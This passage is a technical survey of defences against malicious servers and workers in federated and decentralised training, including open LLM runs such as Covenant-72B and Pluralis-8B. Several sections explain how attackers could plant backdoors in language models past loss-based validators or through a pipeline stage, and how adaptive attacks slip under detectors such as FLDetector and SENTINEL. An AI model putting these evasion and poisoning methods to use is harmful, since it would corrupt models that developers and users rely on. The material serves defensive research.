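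The experiments ran 333 training steps between these exchanges. The robust rule in step 4 is minimum-diameter averaging. If f of the n gradients may be bad, the server picks the n − f gradients for which the greatest distance between any two is smallest, and averages them.

The method doesn't wait for every reply, so an honest majority of servers isn't enough. To withstand f bad servers, each machine takes the median of at least 2f + 2 models. This keeps the median within the range of the honest models, and the exchanges then bring the copies closer together on average. Because f servers may never reply, the job needs at least 3f + 2 servers, which is five to withstand one bad server, eight for two and twenty for six. Fewer than a third of the workers can be bad, as in the earlier calculation for late replies.

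The main drawback is extra traffic. With 20 workers and five servers, each training step takes 100 model transfers and 100 gradient transfers, instead of 20 of each. In tests without attackers, ByzSGD took about 32% longer than ordinary training software to reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its final accuracy was about 5% lower. The effect on the number of updates per second was larger. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report an overhead of 28% to 220%, depending on the set-up.

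A faster version assumes that messages arrive on time. Each worker then downloads one model per step and tests whether it fits the worker's own prediction of the next model. If it doesn't, the worker tries another server. This version reduced the overhead to between 24% and 176%.

Minimum-diameter averaging also becomes impractical with many workers, because the server may have to compare every possible set of gradients. There are 38,760 ways to leave out six gradients of 20, but more than 10^25 ways to leave out 30 of 100.

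The experiments used up to 20 workers and six servers in a research cluster with fast connections. Training succeeded with one bad server, whether the server reversed its parameters, set a tenth of them to zero, replaced them with random numbers or multiplied them by about 1.035. Bad workers did more damage. Accuracy fell from 67% to about 40% when eight of them sent false gradients that stayed within the normal variation among honest ones.

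| | Fed-MS | ByzSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Servers needed to withstand two bad ones | 5 | 8 |
| Bad devices or workers allowed | None | Fewer than a third |
| Where each device sends its update | One random server | Every server |
| Late replies | Waits for every server | Continues without the slowest |
| Data on different devices | Tested on unequal data | Proof assumes similar data |

Fed-MS wasn't the first defence against bad parameter servers. It added an upload method that needs much less communication, and tests on unequal data, but it dropped protection against bad devices. ByzSGD would better protect a coordinator that hands out its own data and has fast links. Neither method is enough by itself for private data on phones or sensors.

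*ABD-HFL* (An, Fdida and colleagues, 2025) presents a decentralised form of hierarchical training designed to resist Byzantine participants.

### What tests of layered training found

In *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*, Alqattan, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how adding layers of servers changes the effect of attacks. They simulated 100 devices in three arrangements. In the two-level system, the devices reported directly to a central server. The three-level system put 20 regional edge servers in between, with five devices each. The four-level system added four more edge servers above the regional ones, each collecting models from five of them. Every server took a plain average. The researchers made 1, 5 or 10 devices or regional servers malicious and assumed the machines above them were secure.

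When malicious regional servers reversed the sign of every parameter, the error rate of the three-level system rose by at most 0.4 percentage points on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose by 3 to 4 points in both layered systems, even when 10 of the 20 regional servers were malicious.

Alqattan and colleagues say the layers smooth out the bad models, but this can't be the whole explanation. If five of 20 servers reverse their models, the average is about half the honest model. Halving all the parameters of an image classifier often leaves the ranking of its answers much the same, so a small effect is plausible. But if ten do, the honest and reversed parameters should nearly cancel, leaving a model that can only guess. Perhaps the attack didn't affect every round, or the devices' later training repaired the damage.

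These figures don't show that plain averaging is safe. Reversing a model doesn't change the size of its parameters, so the malicious servers never sent the enormous values that let a single server determine a plain average.

Adding layers also weakened untargeted attacks by devices. Ten devices with random labels raised the error rate on handwritten digits by only 0.2 points. Ten devices that reversed their models did considerable harm in the two-level system but much less in the layered ones. Longer training may explain part of that difference, though, because the devices reported 20 times in the two-level system, 40 times in the three-level one and 120 times in the four-level one.

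Backdoors followed the opposite pattern. Of the three arrangements, they succeeded most often with four levels and least often with two. They also became more effective when the malicious devices were in an area covered by two edge servers. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed steady throughout. A device covered by two servers can report to both, so its update may reach the central average by two routes. The coordinator can reduce this advantage by giving each device one identity across all edge servers and counting its update only once.

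Alqattan, Snasel and colleagues (2025) studied how easily the central server can spot malicious edge servers. In *Analysis of deep learning under adversarial attacks in hierarchical federated learning*, they found that the four-level system held up well against attacks concentrated in one region but poorly against attacks spread across regions.

For example, suppose the honest value of a parameter is 1.0 and four of the 20 regional servers send −1.0. If all four report to the same higher-level server, its average is −0.6 while the other three averages are 1.0. The false value stands out, and the median of the four averages is still 1.0. If one bad server reports to each of the four higher-level servers, all four averages are 0.6, so none stands out and the median is also 0.6.

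Alqattan and colleagues also warn that an attacker can design a model that looks normal by one measure, such as distance, but differs greatly by another. They therefore propose a score that combines four measures of how much each edge server's model differs from the others. This score can't detect a difference that earlier averaging has hidden, so the central server would need to see the models from the regional servers as well.

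### Auditing an aggregator

The coordinator can also audit the averaging. Recomputing an average takes far less work than recomputing a gradient, and it doesn't require access to anyone's training data. Each device signs its update and keeps a copy. After an edge server reports its result, the coordinator sometimes asks the devices beneath it for their signed updates and recomputes the average.

The overhead is mostly traffic. If 20 edge servers have 100 devices each and the coordinator audits them at a rate of 2%, it collects an average of 40 extra models per round. It normally receives only 20, so even this low rate triples the traffic to the central server.

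A bad edge server can still leave out an honest device and blame a poor connection. The coordinator can compare the devices' own records with the edge server's list, but it may not be able to tell whether the device or the server is at fault. It should at least notice if the same devices are repeatedly missing from the list. The coordinator also needs to verify the devices' identities, or the edge server could invent devices and sign updates for them.

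An audit of this kind lets the coordinator see individual updates. Many projects try to prevent exactly that, because updates can reveal private data.

### Hiding updates from the server that should inspect them

Secure aggregation protects privacy by letting a server learn the total of the updates without learning any single one.

Suppose three devices want to report 1.0, 0.9 and −19. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its value and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 40 for the first and second devices, −12 for the first and third, and 25 for the second and third, the devices send:

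- 1.0 + 40 − 12 = 29
- 0.9 − 40 + 25 = −14.1
- −19 + 12 − 25 = −32

The total is −17.1, the same as it would be without the secret numbers. But the server can no longer detect that the third device sent something strange. As with radio signals that add up in the air, most robust rules stop working because they need each update separately.

*PPBR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around this by letting each server see only a rough summary. Each device takes a random sample of its model's parameters and calculates the proportions that are positive, negative and zero. It adds noise to these three numbers and sends them to its edge server. The edge server sorts the devices into two clusters by their proportions and keeps only the larger one. The remaining devices then send masked updates, from which the edge server obtains only a disguised average.

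The central server does a second check, using a form of encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it. This lets it find the length of each edge server's average without seeing the average. It drops averages whose length is far from the median, shortens any others that are longer than the median, and combines all those it kept.

In a simulation with 240 devices, 30% of them bad, and unequal data, this method came closer to attack-free accuracy than six other robust rules under every attack tested. Each device needed less than half a second of extra computation per round. The encrypted messages came to 36 megabytes per round for a small digit classifier and 133 megabytes for a larger model trained on pictures of clothing. He and colleagues consider this acceptable on a 5G network, but at 10 megabits per second, 133 megabytes would take nearly two minutes to transfer.

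Each device reports its own proportions in the summaries, and nothing in these steps checks them against the masked update it sends later. A malicious device could therefore report normal-looking proportions and then send an update that doesn't match them.

The protection against bad edge servers is weaker still. A bad edge server can skip the first filter, because the filter runs on that server. The central server checks only length, and reversing an average doesn't change its length. He and colleagues include bad edge servers among the possible attackers, but their attack experiments concentrate on bad devices.

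*RaSA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses dishonest edge servers more directly. It combines secure aggregation with a verification method that can detect malicious behaviour by an edge server. It also adds redundancy, so that the total can still be computed despite dropouts and slow links, and it weights updates to allow for unequal data. Its decoding step was 1.33 to 6.4 times as fast as in earlier schemes of this type. However, even a correctly computed total can include a false update from a device.

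### Votes, secret shares and error correction

*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) reduces the need for inspection by limiting what each participant is supposed to send. For each parameter, a device votes +1 or −1, the sign of its gradient. Each edge server takes the majority vote of its devices, and the central server takes the majority of the edge servers' results, giving more weight to larger groups. A bad device can't dominate the result by sending an enormous number, because the only valid votes are +1 and −1.

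The devices use secret sharing to hide their individual votes from the edge server, which learns only which side won. A further procedure hides each edge server's result from the central server:

1. Each pair of edge servers agrees on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts, as in the example above. Each server then has a mask, and all the masks add up to zero.
2. Each edge server multiplies its result by the weight of its group and adds its mask.
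3. It splits this masked value into shares and gives one share to every edge server.
4. The central server announces a random number. Each edge server uses it to combine the shares it holds and publishes the answer, which shows whether all the shares fit together.
5. The edge servers forward their shares to the central server, which reconstructs each masked value and adds them up. The masks cancel, leaving the weighted total of the votes.

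The shares work like points on a line. Suppose there are five edge servers and one of them has a masked value of 7. It takes a line with height 7 at position 0 and a random slope, say 3, and gives each server the height at one of the positions 1 to 5, which are 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22. A single share reveals nothing about the 7, but any two correct shares are enough to draw the line and read off its height at position 0.

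The extra shares correct errors. If the third server forwards 30 instead of 16, the other four points still lie on the same line, so the central server can ignore the 30 and recover 7. To withstand more bad servers, the method replaces the line with a curve of higher degree t, where t is the number of bad servers it is designed to withstand. With Q edge servers, it can correct e false shares and fill in s missing ones if

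2e + s ≤ Q − t − 1

With five servers and t set to 1, it can cope with one false share and one missing share at the same time.

Step 4 deals with a server that hands out shares that don't lie on a line, such as 10, 13, 17, 25 and 22, and so have no single correct value to recover. The sum of several lines is also a line, so the combined answers should lie on one. If a server's shares don't, the combined answers almost certainly won't either, and the central server then abandons the round.

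The standard version works only if fewer than a quarter of the edge servers are bad. It can correct for one bad server out of five and two out of ten, but none out of four. This is stricter than the limit of about a third in ByzSGD or just under a half in Fed-MS. The privacy guarantee fails if the central server works with some of the edge servers to uncover the masks.

Joo and colleagues tested the scheme with ten edge servers, three devices per server, and motion-sensor data from six kinds of activity. The table gives the accuracy when some edge servers handed out inconsistent shares.

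| Bad edge servers | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| 1 | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| 2 | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 90.1% |

Three bad servers are more than the scheme can correct, so every round failed the check, the central server abandoned it, and the model learned almost nothing. Without the check, the attack reversed only three of the ten votes, and training continued with little harm. Joo and colleagues suggest decoding each server's shares separately after a failed check, so that the central server can identify the bad server and continue without it. The experiments didn't include this step.

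The scheme also can't detect an edge server that consistently misreports its group's vote. If the group votes +1, the server can create valid shares of −1. Joo and colleagues calculate that each such false vote changes the weighted total by at most twice the group's weight.

Suppose ten edge servers each have a weight of 3, and their honest votes would favour +1 by eight to two. The weighted total is 24 − 6 = 18. If two of the eight lie, the total falls to 6, which still favours +1. If the honest vote were six to four, the total would be 6, and two lies from the majority would bring it to −6 and reverse the outcome. In the experiment, three servers that reversed their votes lowered accuracy by only about 1.6 points, because few of the votes were close.

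This limit assumes that a lying server still casts a valid vote. But the masks hide the value from the central server, and the consistency check tests only whether the shares fit together, so a server could share a number of much larger magnitude. In the eight-to-two example, a single server on the winning side could report −27 instead of 3. This would change the total to −12, which reverses the majority but is still a possible result of an honest vote.

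To close this gap, each edge server would have to prove that its hidden report is a valid vote, and preferably that it matches what its devices sent. Joo and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs as a possible way to confirm the reported result but leave that to future work. Until such a proof is available, a coordinator that needs protection from hostile aggregators must let a trusted machine see the individual updates, or at least each edge server's separate result.

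## Language models trained on strangers' machines

In 2026, two groups trained large language models using machines they didn't own. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that the company Pluralis Research opened to outside contributors.

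Few of these machines were edge servers in the strict sense. The organisers of Covenant-72B expected each contributor to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which are data-centre chips. Just over half of the contributors' machines for Pluralis-8B used high-end gaming cards, but 22% had a data-centre card. The runs are relevant here because, as in edge training, strangers owned many of the machines, and the machines communicated over the ordinary internet and joined and left throughout.

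| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 500 billion tokens |
| What each contributor held | The whole model | One slice of it |
| Contributors' machines at any time | About 24 groups of GPUs | About 60 single GPUs, beside 44 of the organisers' own |
| Contributors in total | At least 70 accounts | 330 machines from 176 operators |
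| Who averaged the updates | Every contributor | The organisers |

### Covenant-72B

Each contributor trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then shared an update compressed to less than 1/146 of its original size. Exchanging updates took about 70 seconds over connections no faster than 500 megabits per second, so the GPUs spent about 94.5% of their time training. In each round, an average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates, and an average of 16.9 of those updates (maximum 20) went into the model.

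Lidin and colleagues treat the 70 accounts as a minimum for the number of participants, since an account could change hands during the run. But one owner could also have held several accounts, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent owners. The paper doesn't give the number of owners, which is needed to estimate exposure.

The finished model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text.

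| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 80.4% |
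| OpenBookQA (applying basic science facts) | 44.0% | 49.4% |

Covenant-72B scored higher than LLaMA-2-70B on two tests and lower on five, and its average was 1.8 percentage points lower. The two models used different data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of open participation. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and a model that matches it is still far behind the best current models. The scores do show that a changing group of strangers can train a model of this size without ruining it, but not whether any of them tried to ruin it.

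### How Gauntlet scores a contribution

The run used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had introduced with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays contributors in digital tokens. A machine called a validator scores the contributions. One round works like this:

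1. Each contributor trains on text assigned to it and uploads its update to its own cloud storage before a deadline.
2. The validator runs quick checks for missing or late updates, wrong formats, and contributors whose copy of the model has drifted from the official one.
3. It picks a few contributors and measures how much each update, applied alone, lowers the model's loss on randomly chosen text.
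4. It repeats this measurement on the text assigned to that contributor.
5. It updates a running ranking and selects the contributors with the best overall scores.
6. Every contributor downloads the selected updates, scales them by their median length and takes a plain average.

The score in step 3 is

L(w) − L(w − βΔ)

where L is the loss on the test text, w the current parameters, Δ the contributor's update and β a small step size. These scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a contributor that does the same thing each time. The validator therefore compares only contributors tested in the same round, and uses a rating system designed for multiplayer games to combine the results over time.

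Step 4 catches contributors who copy others' updates. Suppose an update lowers the loss on random text from 2.500 to 2.498 and on the contributor's assigned text from 2.500 to 2.495. The loss fell more on the assigned text, as it should after training on it, so the contributor gets a mark of +1. A copied update would be about equally likely to lower the loss more on either text, so a copier's marks of +1 and −1 would roughly cancel. The validator multiplies the running average of these marks by the contributor's rating, so a copier's score ends up near zero. In the 2025 version, each failed quick check also cut the running average by a quarter, so five failures in a row reduced it to 24% of its previous value.

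The scaling in step 6 stops one enormous update from dominating the average. If one of 17 contributors reverses its update, the average keeps about 88% of its honest value, however large the numbers were before scaling. Colluders can do damage out of proportion to their number, because the random parts of honest updates partly cancel in the average while the colluders' updates all point the same way.

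### What a test of the loss can miss

Gauntlet tests whether an update is useful, not whether the contributor calculated it correctly. Contributors may change the training program or use extra data, and the payments encourage this if it improves the result. The validator therefore has no exact answer to compare with an update, whereas in an audit it would.

An attacker could use this freedom to plant a backdoor by training on the assigned text together with a few examples of the hidden behaviour. The update would still lower the loss, and lower it more on the assigned text than on random text. The validator would detect the backdoor only if its test text happened to include the input that triggers it, which the attacker chooses.

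The validator also tests only some of the updates. In the 2025 run it could compare five contributors per round. At that rate, with 24 contributors, it would test each one about once every five rounds, and a single bad update from a well-ranked contributor would have a 79% chance of going untested. Lidin and colleagues warn that their system may fail to detect some malicious behaviour, and that one bad value can do damage before the validator lowers the sender's score. The scaling step limits that damage but has little effect on a backdoor built up over many rounds.

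Gauntlet's payments discourage one owner from posing as several contributors. In the 2025 version, a contributor's payment rises with the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score, so ten GPUs working as one contributor should earn more than ten separate accounts. But an attacker who wants influence benefits from having more accounts, because every selected account has the same weight in the average. The cost of hardware is probably the stronger protection. Filling ten of the 20 places in Covenant-72B with contributors that met the stated requirement would take 80 B200 GPUs.

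About 30% of the submitted updates never reached the model, even though there were usually free places. Some probably failed a check. Lidin and colleagues mention poor quality and suspected copying as possible reasons but don't say how many updates failed for each. They also report no test of a deliberate attack on the run.

### Who checks the validator

Covenant-72B avoided the danger of a bad aggregator by letting every contributor compute the average. But contributors still needed a list of which updates to include. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the most stake (tokens deposited as security) supplied this list and the saved copies of the model. A dishonest validator in that position could exclude honest contributors and select its own accomplices. Everyone else would then average the wrong updates, even if they did the calculation correctly.

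Bittensor combines several validators' scores to decide payments, and can penalise dishonest validators. This gives less protection if one validator alone chooses the updates. The payments also depend heavily on wealth. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes the rewards as based on stake, and calculates that giving performance more weight would hardly change how validators' rewards correlate with stake or with performance.

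Other participants could check much of the validator's work, because they can all read the stored updates. Someone with a copy of the model could repeat the loss tests and publish any large discrepancy. This would require a GPU able to run the model, agreement on which test text to use, and someone to pay for it. Until validators routinely check one another this way, a coordinator that copies this design should run the leading validator itself.

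### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B was too large to train on a single gaming card, so Pluralis divided the model into seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines. In each of the five middle stages, it ran four machines of its own and let contributors supply about twelve more. A machine called a trainer takes one piece of text at a time and chooses one worker in each stage. It passes the activations from each worker to the next, then passes the gradients back along the same route.

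Slow connections would normally make this impractical. The activations for one piece of text would come to 671 megabits at every boundary between stages, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that workers could send these activations at about a hundredth of that size. Workers with the same slice of the model also have to keep their copies in sync. Every 20 training steps, they average a different 5% of their parameters, so averaging all of them takes 400 steps.

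Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. It processed about 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a comparable run in a data centre. Its final loss was 2.41. A reference run on reliable machines covered a little under half as many steps and had a slightly lower loss over those steps.

Around step 40,000, a large group of contributors' machines left at the same moment. The loss was briefly disturbed but recovered within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues suggest that an operator may have withdrawn, or that a hosting company or network may have had an outage. Such shared failures are why ownership matters so much in an exposure estimate. The 176 operators ran about two machines each on average, but the paper doesn't report how many the largest operator ran.

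### The Authorizer and the rules for leaving

Pluralis's main protection was to screen machines before they joined. A service called the Authorizer checked whether each machine had enough memory, a fast connection and an address that other machines could reach. It also checked whether the machine was running an unmodified copy of the training program. Each accepted machine received a signed credential, and other machines would not communicate with any machine that lacked one. The credentials expired quickly, so the organisers could expel a machine by not renewing its credential.

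The Authorizer rejected more than 99.9% of 3.3 million requests to join, mostly because the run was full. Fewer than 0.5% failed for reasons such as an outdated or modified program, a blocked connection or an invalid access token. The paper groups these reasons together, so it doesn't show whether anyone tried to join with a program modified for an attack.

Avraham and colleagues don't explain how the software check works, and they mention no hardware attestation. If the program simply reports its own fingerprint, an owner can alter the program and have it report the expected fingerprint anyway. This matters because several other protections run inside the same program:

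- A newcomer spends 400 steps only receiving averaged parameters and another 100 practising on real data before its own parameters count.
- A worker shuts itself down if it finds invalid gradients, loses its connection or fails two of its last three averaging rounds.
- A worker counts the examples it has processed, and this count sets its weight in the average.

All three work well for an honest owner with a faulty or slow machine. An attacker with an altered program could skip the waiting period, ignore the shutdown rules and exaggerate the count.

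Only Pluralis's machines did the averaging, which protected the run from hostile aggregators. But they used a weighted average, and the published procedure doesn't limit how far one worker can move it. A single worker could therefore spoil that portion of the parameters for everyone in its stage by sending enormous numbers.

The experiments tested how the system copes with breakdowns. In one series with a smaller model, the researchers made workers stop responding or leave during an averaging round. Training slowed clearly when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed the rounds, and recovered after the faulty ones left. These tests did not include workers sending false numbers. The run is good evidence that training can survive constant turnover, but it provides little evidence about whether training can resist a determined attacker.

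### Why robust averaging can't protect a split model

Robust aggregation rules depend on honest gradients estimating the same thing, but each set of activations describes a particular piece of text. If three workers in a stage are processing a recipe, a news report and a poem, the median of their activations describes none of these, and the next stage needs a separate result for each.

Having two workers process every text would reveal false results but halve training speed. Spot checks can be too slow, because some attacks do serious damage within a few steps. With SENTINEL, Dolatabadi and colleagues instead look for activations and gradients that differ too much from what a stage usually produces.

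A trusted machine called a verifier sits between each pair of stages and sees everything that passes. It keeps a running average of the activations:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × average of the current activations

It does the same for gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. When a worker sends its result, the verifier measures the result's distance from the running average in four ways: the average difference between entries, the share of entries with the opposite sign, the difference in the overall pattern of the numbers after rescaling, and the difference in the spread of their values. The verifier treats a result that fails any of these tests as a violation.

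The verifier adjusts its thresholds during training. It takes the distances from recent acceptable results and finds their median and the range of the middle half. Suppose the median is 1.0 and the middle half lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a range of 0.2. With the usual multiplier of 1.5, the verifier flags any result whose distance differs from the median by at least 1.5 times that range, or 0.3. The limits are therefore about 0.7 and 1.3. Without the lower limit, a worker could skip the calculation and return something close to the running average without being flagged. The verifier then changes the multiplier to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1%.

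Honest workers sometimes produce odd results, so one small violation doesn't lead to a ban. Each violation adds one to the worker's count, and 100 clean steps in a row remove one. The verifier bans a worker whose count reaches five, or at once if a result is 100 times over the threshold. A worker that commits one violation every 101 steps would never be banned, but it would gain little. When the verifier flags a result, it sends its stored average gradient back instead. It also notifies the verifiers further along, so that they don't count inherited errors against honest workers.

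### How well SENTINEL works

Most of the experiments trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers. A quarter of the workers in every stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at any one time. The F1 score in the table, given as a percentage, measures how accurately the verifiers banned attackers.

| Attack | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
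|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations set to zero | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations within normal variation | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Random gradients | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients within normal variation | 88% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Reversed gradients | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

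SENTINEL stopped every attack that would have wrecked the model, but it missed reversed gradients completely. This is probably because gradients from different texts vary around an average close to zero, so a gradient of −1 is about as far from the average as the correct value of 1. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that undetected attacks do limited harm, and they prove that this harm shrinks with the threshold. But it can still matter, since a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means that the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average.

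The researchers describe their F1 scores as consistently above 90% in one place and above 85% in another, but several results were lower. With a mixture of attacks and 37.5% of workers malicious, the scores were 87% to 90%. With a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 176 workers, the score was 80%, and the verifiers failed to ban nearly a third of the attackers. In a test with 256 workers and a smaller model, the score for attackers who added noise to activations was 41%.

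Attackers who knew the method did no better in one test. They kept running averages of their own and tried to drift slowly towards a chosen target, but the verifiers caught all of them. Coordinated attacks were more of a problem, because the verifiers began to flag many honest workers if more than about 60% of the malicious ones attacked at the same time.

These results assume that the verifiers are trustworthy, the first and last stages are honest, and every worker is honest at the start, while the verifiers learn what is normal. In the experiments, this honest start took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps. Pluralis-8B came close to meeting these conditions, because Pluralis ran the first and last stages and admitted no outsiders for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps. Its trainers could also act as verifiers, because they already carry all the activations and gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate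 that a trainer costs about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a GPU worker. But Avraham and colleagues don't report using SENTINEL in the run.

SENTINEL also needs an honest majority in every stage, and this would be harder to guarantee. Contributors ran about twelve of the 16 machines in each middle stage of Pluralis-8B, so eight hostile ones in the same stage would be enough to remove the majority. Random placement helps. If a job has p stages with d workers each and assigns workers to stages at random, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the number of malicious workers is no more than

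dp/2 − p√((d/2)·ln(p/ε))

For five stages of 16 workers and a probability of 95%, the formula allows nine malicious workers among the 80. For 16 stages of eight, the layout in most of the SENTINEL experiments, it gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. The experiments avoided this by fixing the malicious share in each stage. A coordinator can't fix that share among strangers, but it can spread each known owner's machines across different stages.

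Even with an honest majority, SENTINEL covers only what passes between stages. Workers can still send false parameters when they average with others in the same stage, so the coordinator needs a robust rule for that averaging too. Training still worked when SENTINEL was combined with Krum (final loss 3.87) and with Bulyan (3.88).

The method does not cover backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controlled one middle stage could plant a backdoor in a billion-parameter model while barely changing its loss on ordinary test data.

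## Testing the defences and watching the training run

A training run can look healthy while somebody plants a backdoor in the model, and a defence that worked in a published experiment may fail with a different model or mix of data. A coordinator should therefore test its defences on a small copy of the job before the run starts. During the run, it needs records that help it notice a bad server and repair the damage.

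### A test plan before the run

The small copy should use the same kind of model and the same aggregation rule as the real job, with data that differ between servers about as much as the coordinator expects. The coordinator can simulate all the servers on its own machines and run these tests in order:

1. Train without attackers, once with plain averaging and once with the defence.
2. Inject simple faults, such as noise, reversed signs, wrong labels and a single enormous number.
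3. Inject attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.
4. Raise the number of bad servers past the number that the defence assumes.
5. Move the bad servers to where they do the most harm.

The first test measures how much the defence reduces accuracy when every server is honest. The coordinator should record accuracy for each class and for each server's kind of data, because the average can be good even if the model never learned to recognise one class, such as owls. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that only 4% measured results for individual participants.

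About 30% of those papers used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is a poor substitute for the real task. When Khan and colleagues had a fifth of the participants attack a trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by 50% on CIFAR-10.

In the simple-fault test, the coordinator should compare the combined gradient with the honest average. In an example from EPFL's *ByzFL Documentation*, three honest servers send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). Their average is (4, 5, 6), and a fourth server sends the reverse, (-4, -5, -6). A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest value in each position gives (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). This removes the attack but also the largest honest values, so the result is only slightly better than the plain average of all four, (2, 2.5, 3).

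The third test matters most, because an attack with fixed settings can make a weak defence look perfect. Suppose a rule averages all the values that are no more than 1 away from the median. Five honest servers send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. If two bad servers both send −0.3, the rule drops their values and returns the honest average of 1.0, but if they both send −0.2, it keeps them and returns 0.66. A tester therefore has to search for the most harmful value, as an attacker would.

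Khan and colleagues adapted an attack to FLDetector, a defence that predicts each server's next update from its previous one and from the latest change in the model. FLDetector treats a server as suspicious if its updates keep differing from the predictions. In the adapted attack, malicious servers compute the same prediction and add an error about as large as the usual prediction error. On handwriting data from different people, FLDetector caught none of the attackers.

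### What ByzFL automates

ByzFL is a free Python library for tests of this kind. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) lists ten robust rules in the library, including MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The library also has four ways of preparing the updates before applying a rule, including bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing. One settings file specifies the number of bad servers, the attacks, the rules and how unequal the data are, and the library runs every combination.

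Two of its attacks adapt to the defence by testing a range of strengths and using the one that moves the combined result furthest from the honest average. Both are optimised one round at a time, so they aren't designed to cause a slow drift over many rounds.

ByzFL summarises the results in a grid, with the number of bad servers along one side and how unequal the data is along the other. For each cell, it takes the model's best accuracy under each attack and reports the lowest. This prevents a rule from looking good because of one easy attack. In an example with ten honest servers, two bad ones and very unequal data, a trimmed mean did well against one adaptive attack but poorly against two others.

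Scoring a model by its best accuracy is a weakness because a model that reaches 80% in round 100 and then collapses to 10% still scores 80%. The coordinator should therefore also look at the accuracy curves, which ByzFL can plot. The attacks named in the paper all try to make the model worse in general, and the simulation has one trusted central server. The coordinator has to add its own tests for backdoors, late replies and dishonest aggregators.

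### One defence against several attacks

*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) compared rules under three attacks. Its new rule, also called FedTether, scores each update based on its squared distance from the coordinate-wise median. Updates with a score of 3 or less keep their full weight. Above 3, the weight falls, to 14% at a score of 4 and 2% at 5. If no update scores above 3, the result is the plain average.

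The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated devices, three of them bad, and unequal data.

| Rule | Hidden attack | Reversed updates | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| MultiKrum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| Geometric median | 60.9% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

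The ranking changes completely from one column to the next, so testing a rule against a single attack is a poor way to judge it. Each figure is an average of five runs, and many results varied by about five points between runs, so gaps of two or three points mean little. A trimmed mean that drops three values from each end should survive noise from three devices, so the test probably dropped fewer.

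The first column is less convincing than it looks. Al-Masri states that the bad devices in the hidden attack don't coordinate, see other updates or adapt to the defence. Plain averaging did as well as any rule, which suggests that the attack did little harm and that the other rules lost accuracy mainly by discarding honest updates. An attacker who knew how FedTether works would keep their update's score just under 3. By the paper's formula, such an update can lie at least 1.58 times as far from the median as a typical one and still keep its full weight. Al-Masri argues that this limits the harm from one device, but leaves adaptive and colluding attackers to future work.

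The study also varied the number of bad devices. Under the hidden attack, adding a fourth bad device lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 56.6% with FedTether, from 49.2% to 31.8% with the median and from 38.7% to 14.8% with MultiKrum, even though MultiKrum received the true number of attackers. For the fifteen-server job that assumes five bad servers, the coordinator should test five, six, seven and eight to see whether its own defence weakens gradually or fails suddenly.

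### Where the bad servers sit

Many tests choose the bad servers at random, but an attacker may be able to choose better ones. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, studied networks without a central server, in which each machine repeatedly averages its model with its neighbours' models. They score a set of bad machines by the average exposure of the honest ones:

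exposure = (1/h) × Σ (weight that honest machines give to bad ones after t rounds of averaging)

Here h is the number of honest machines, and the sum runs over all rounds t and all pairs of honest and bad machines.

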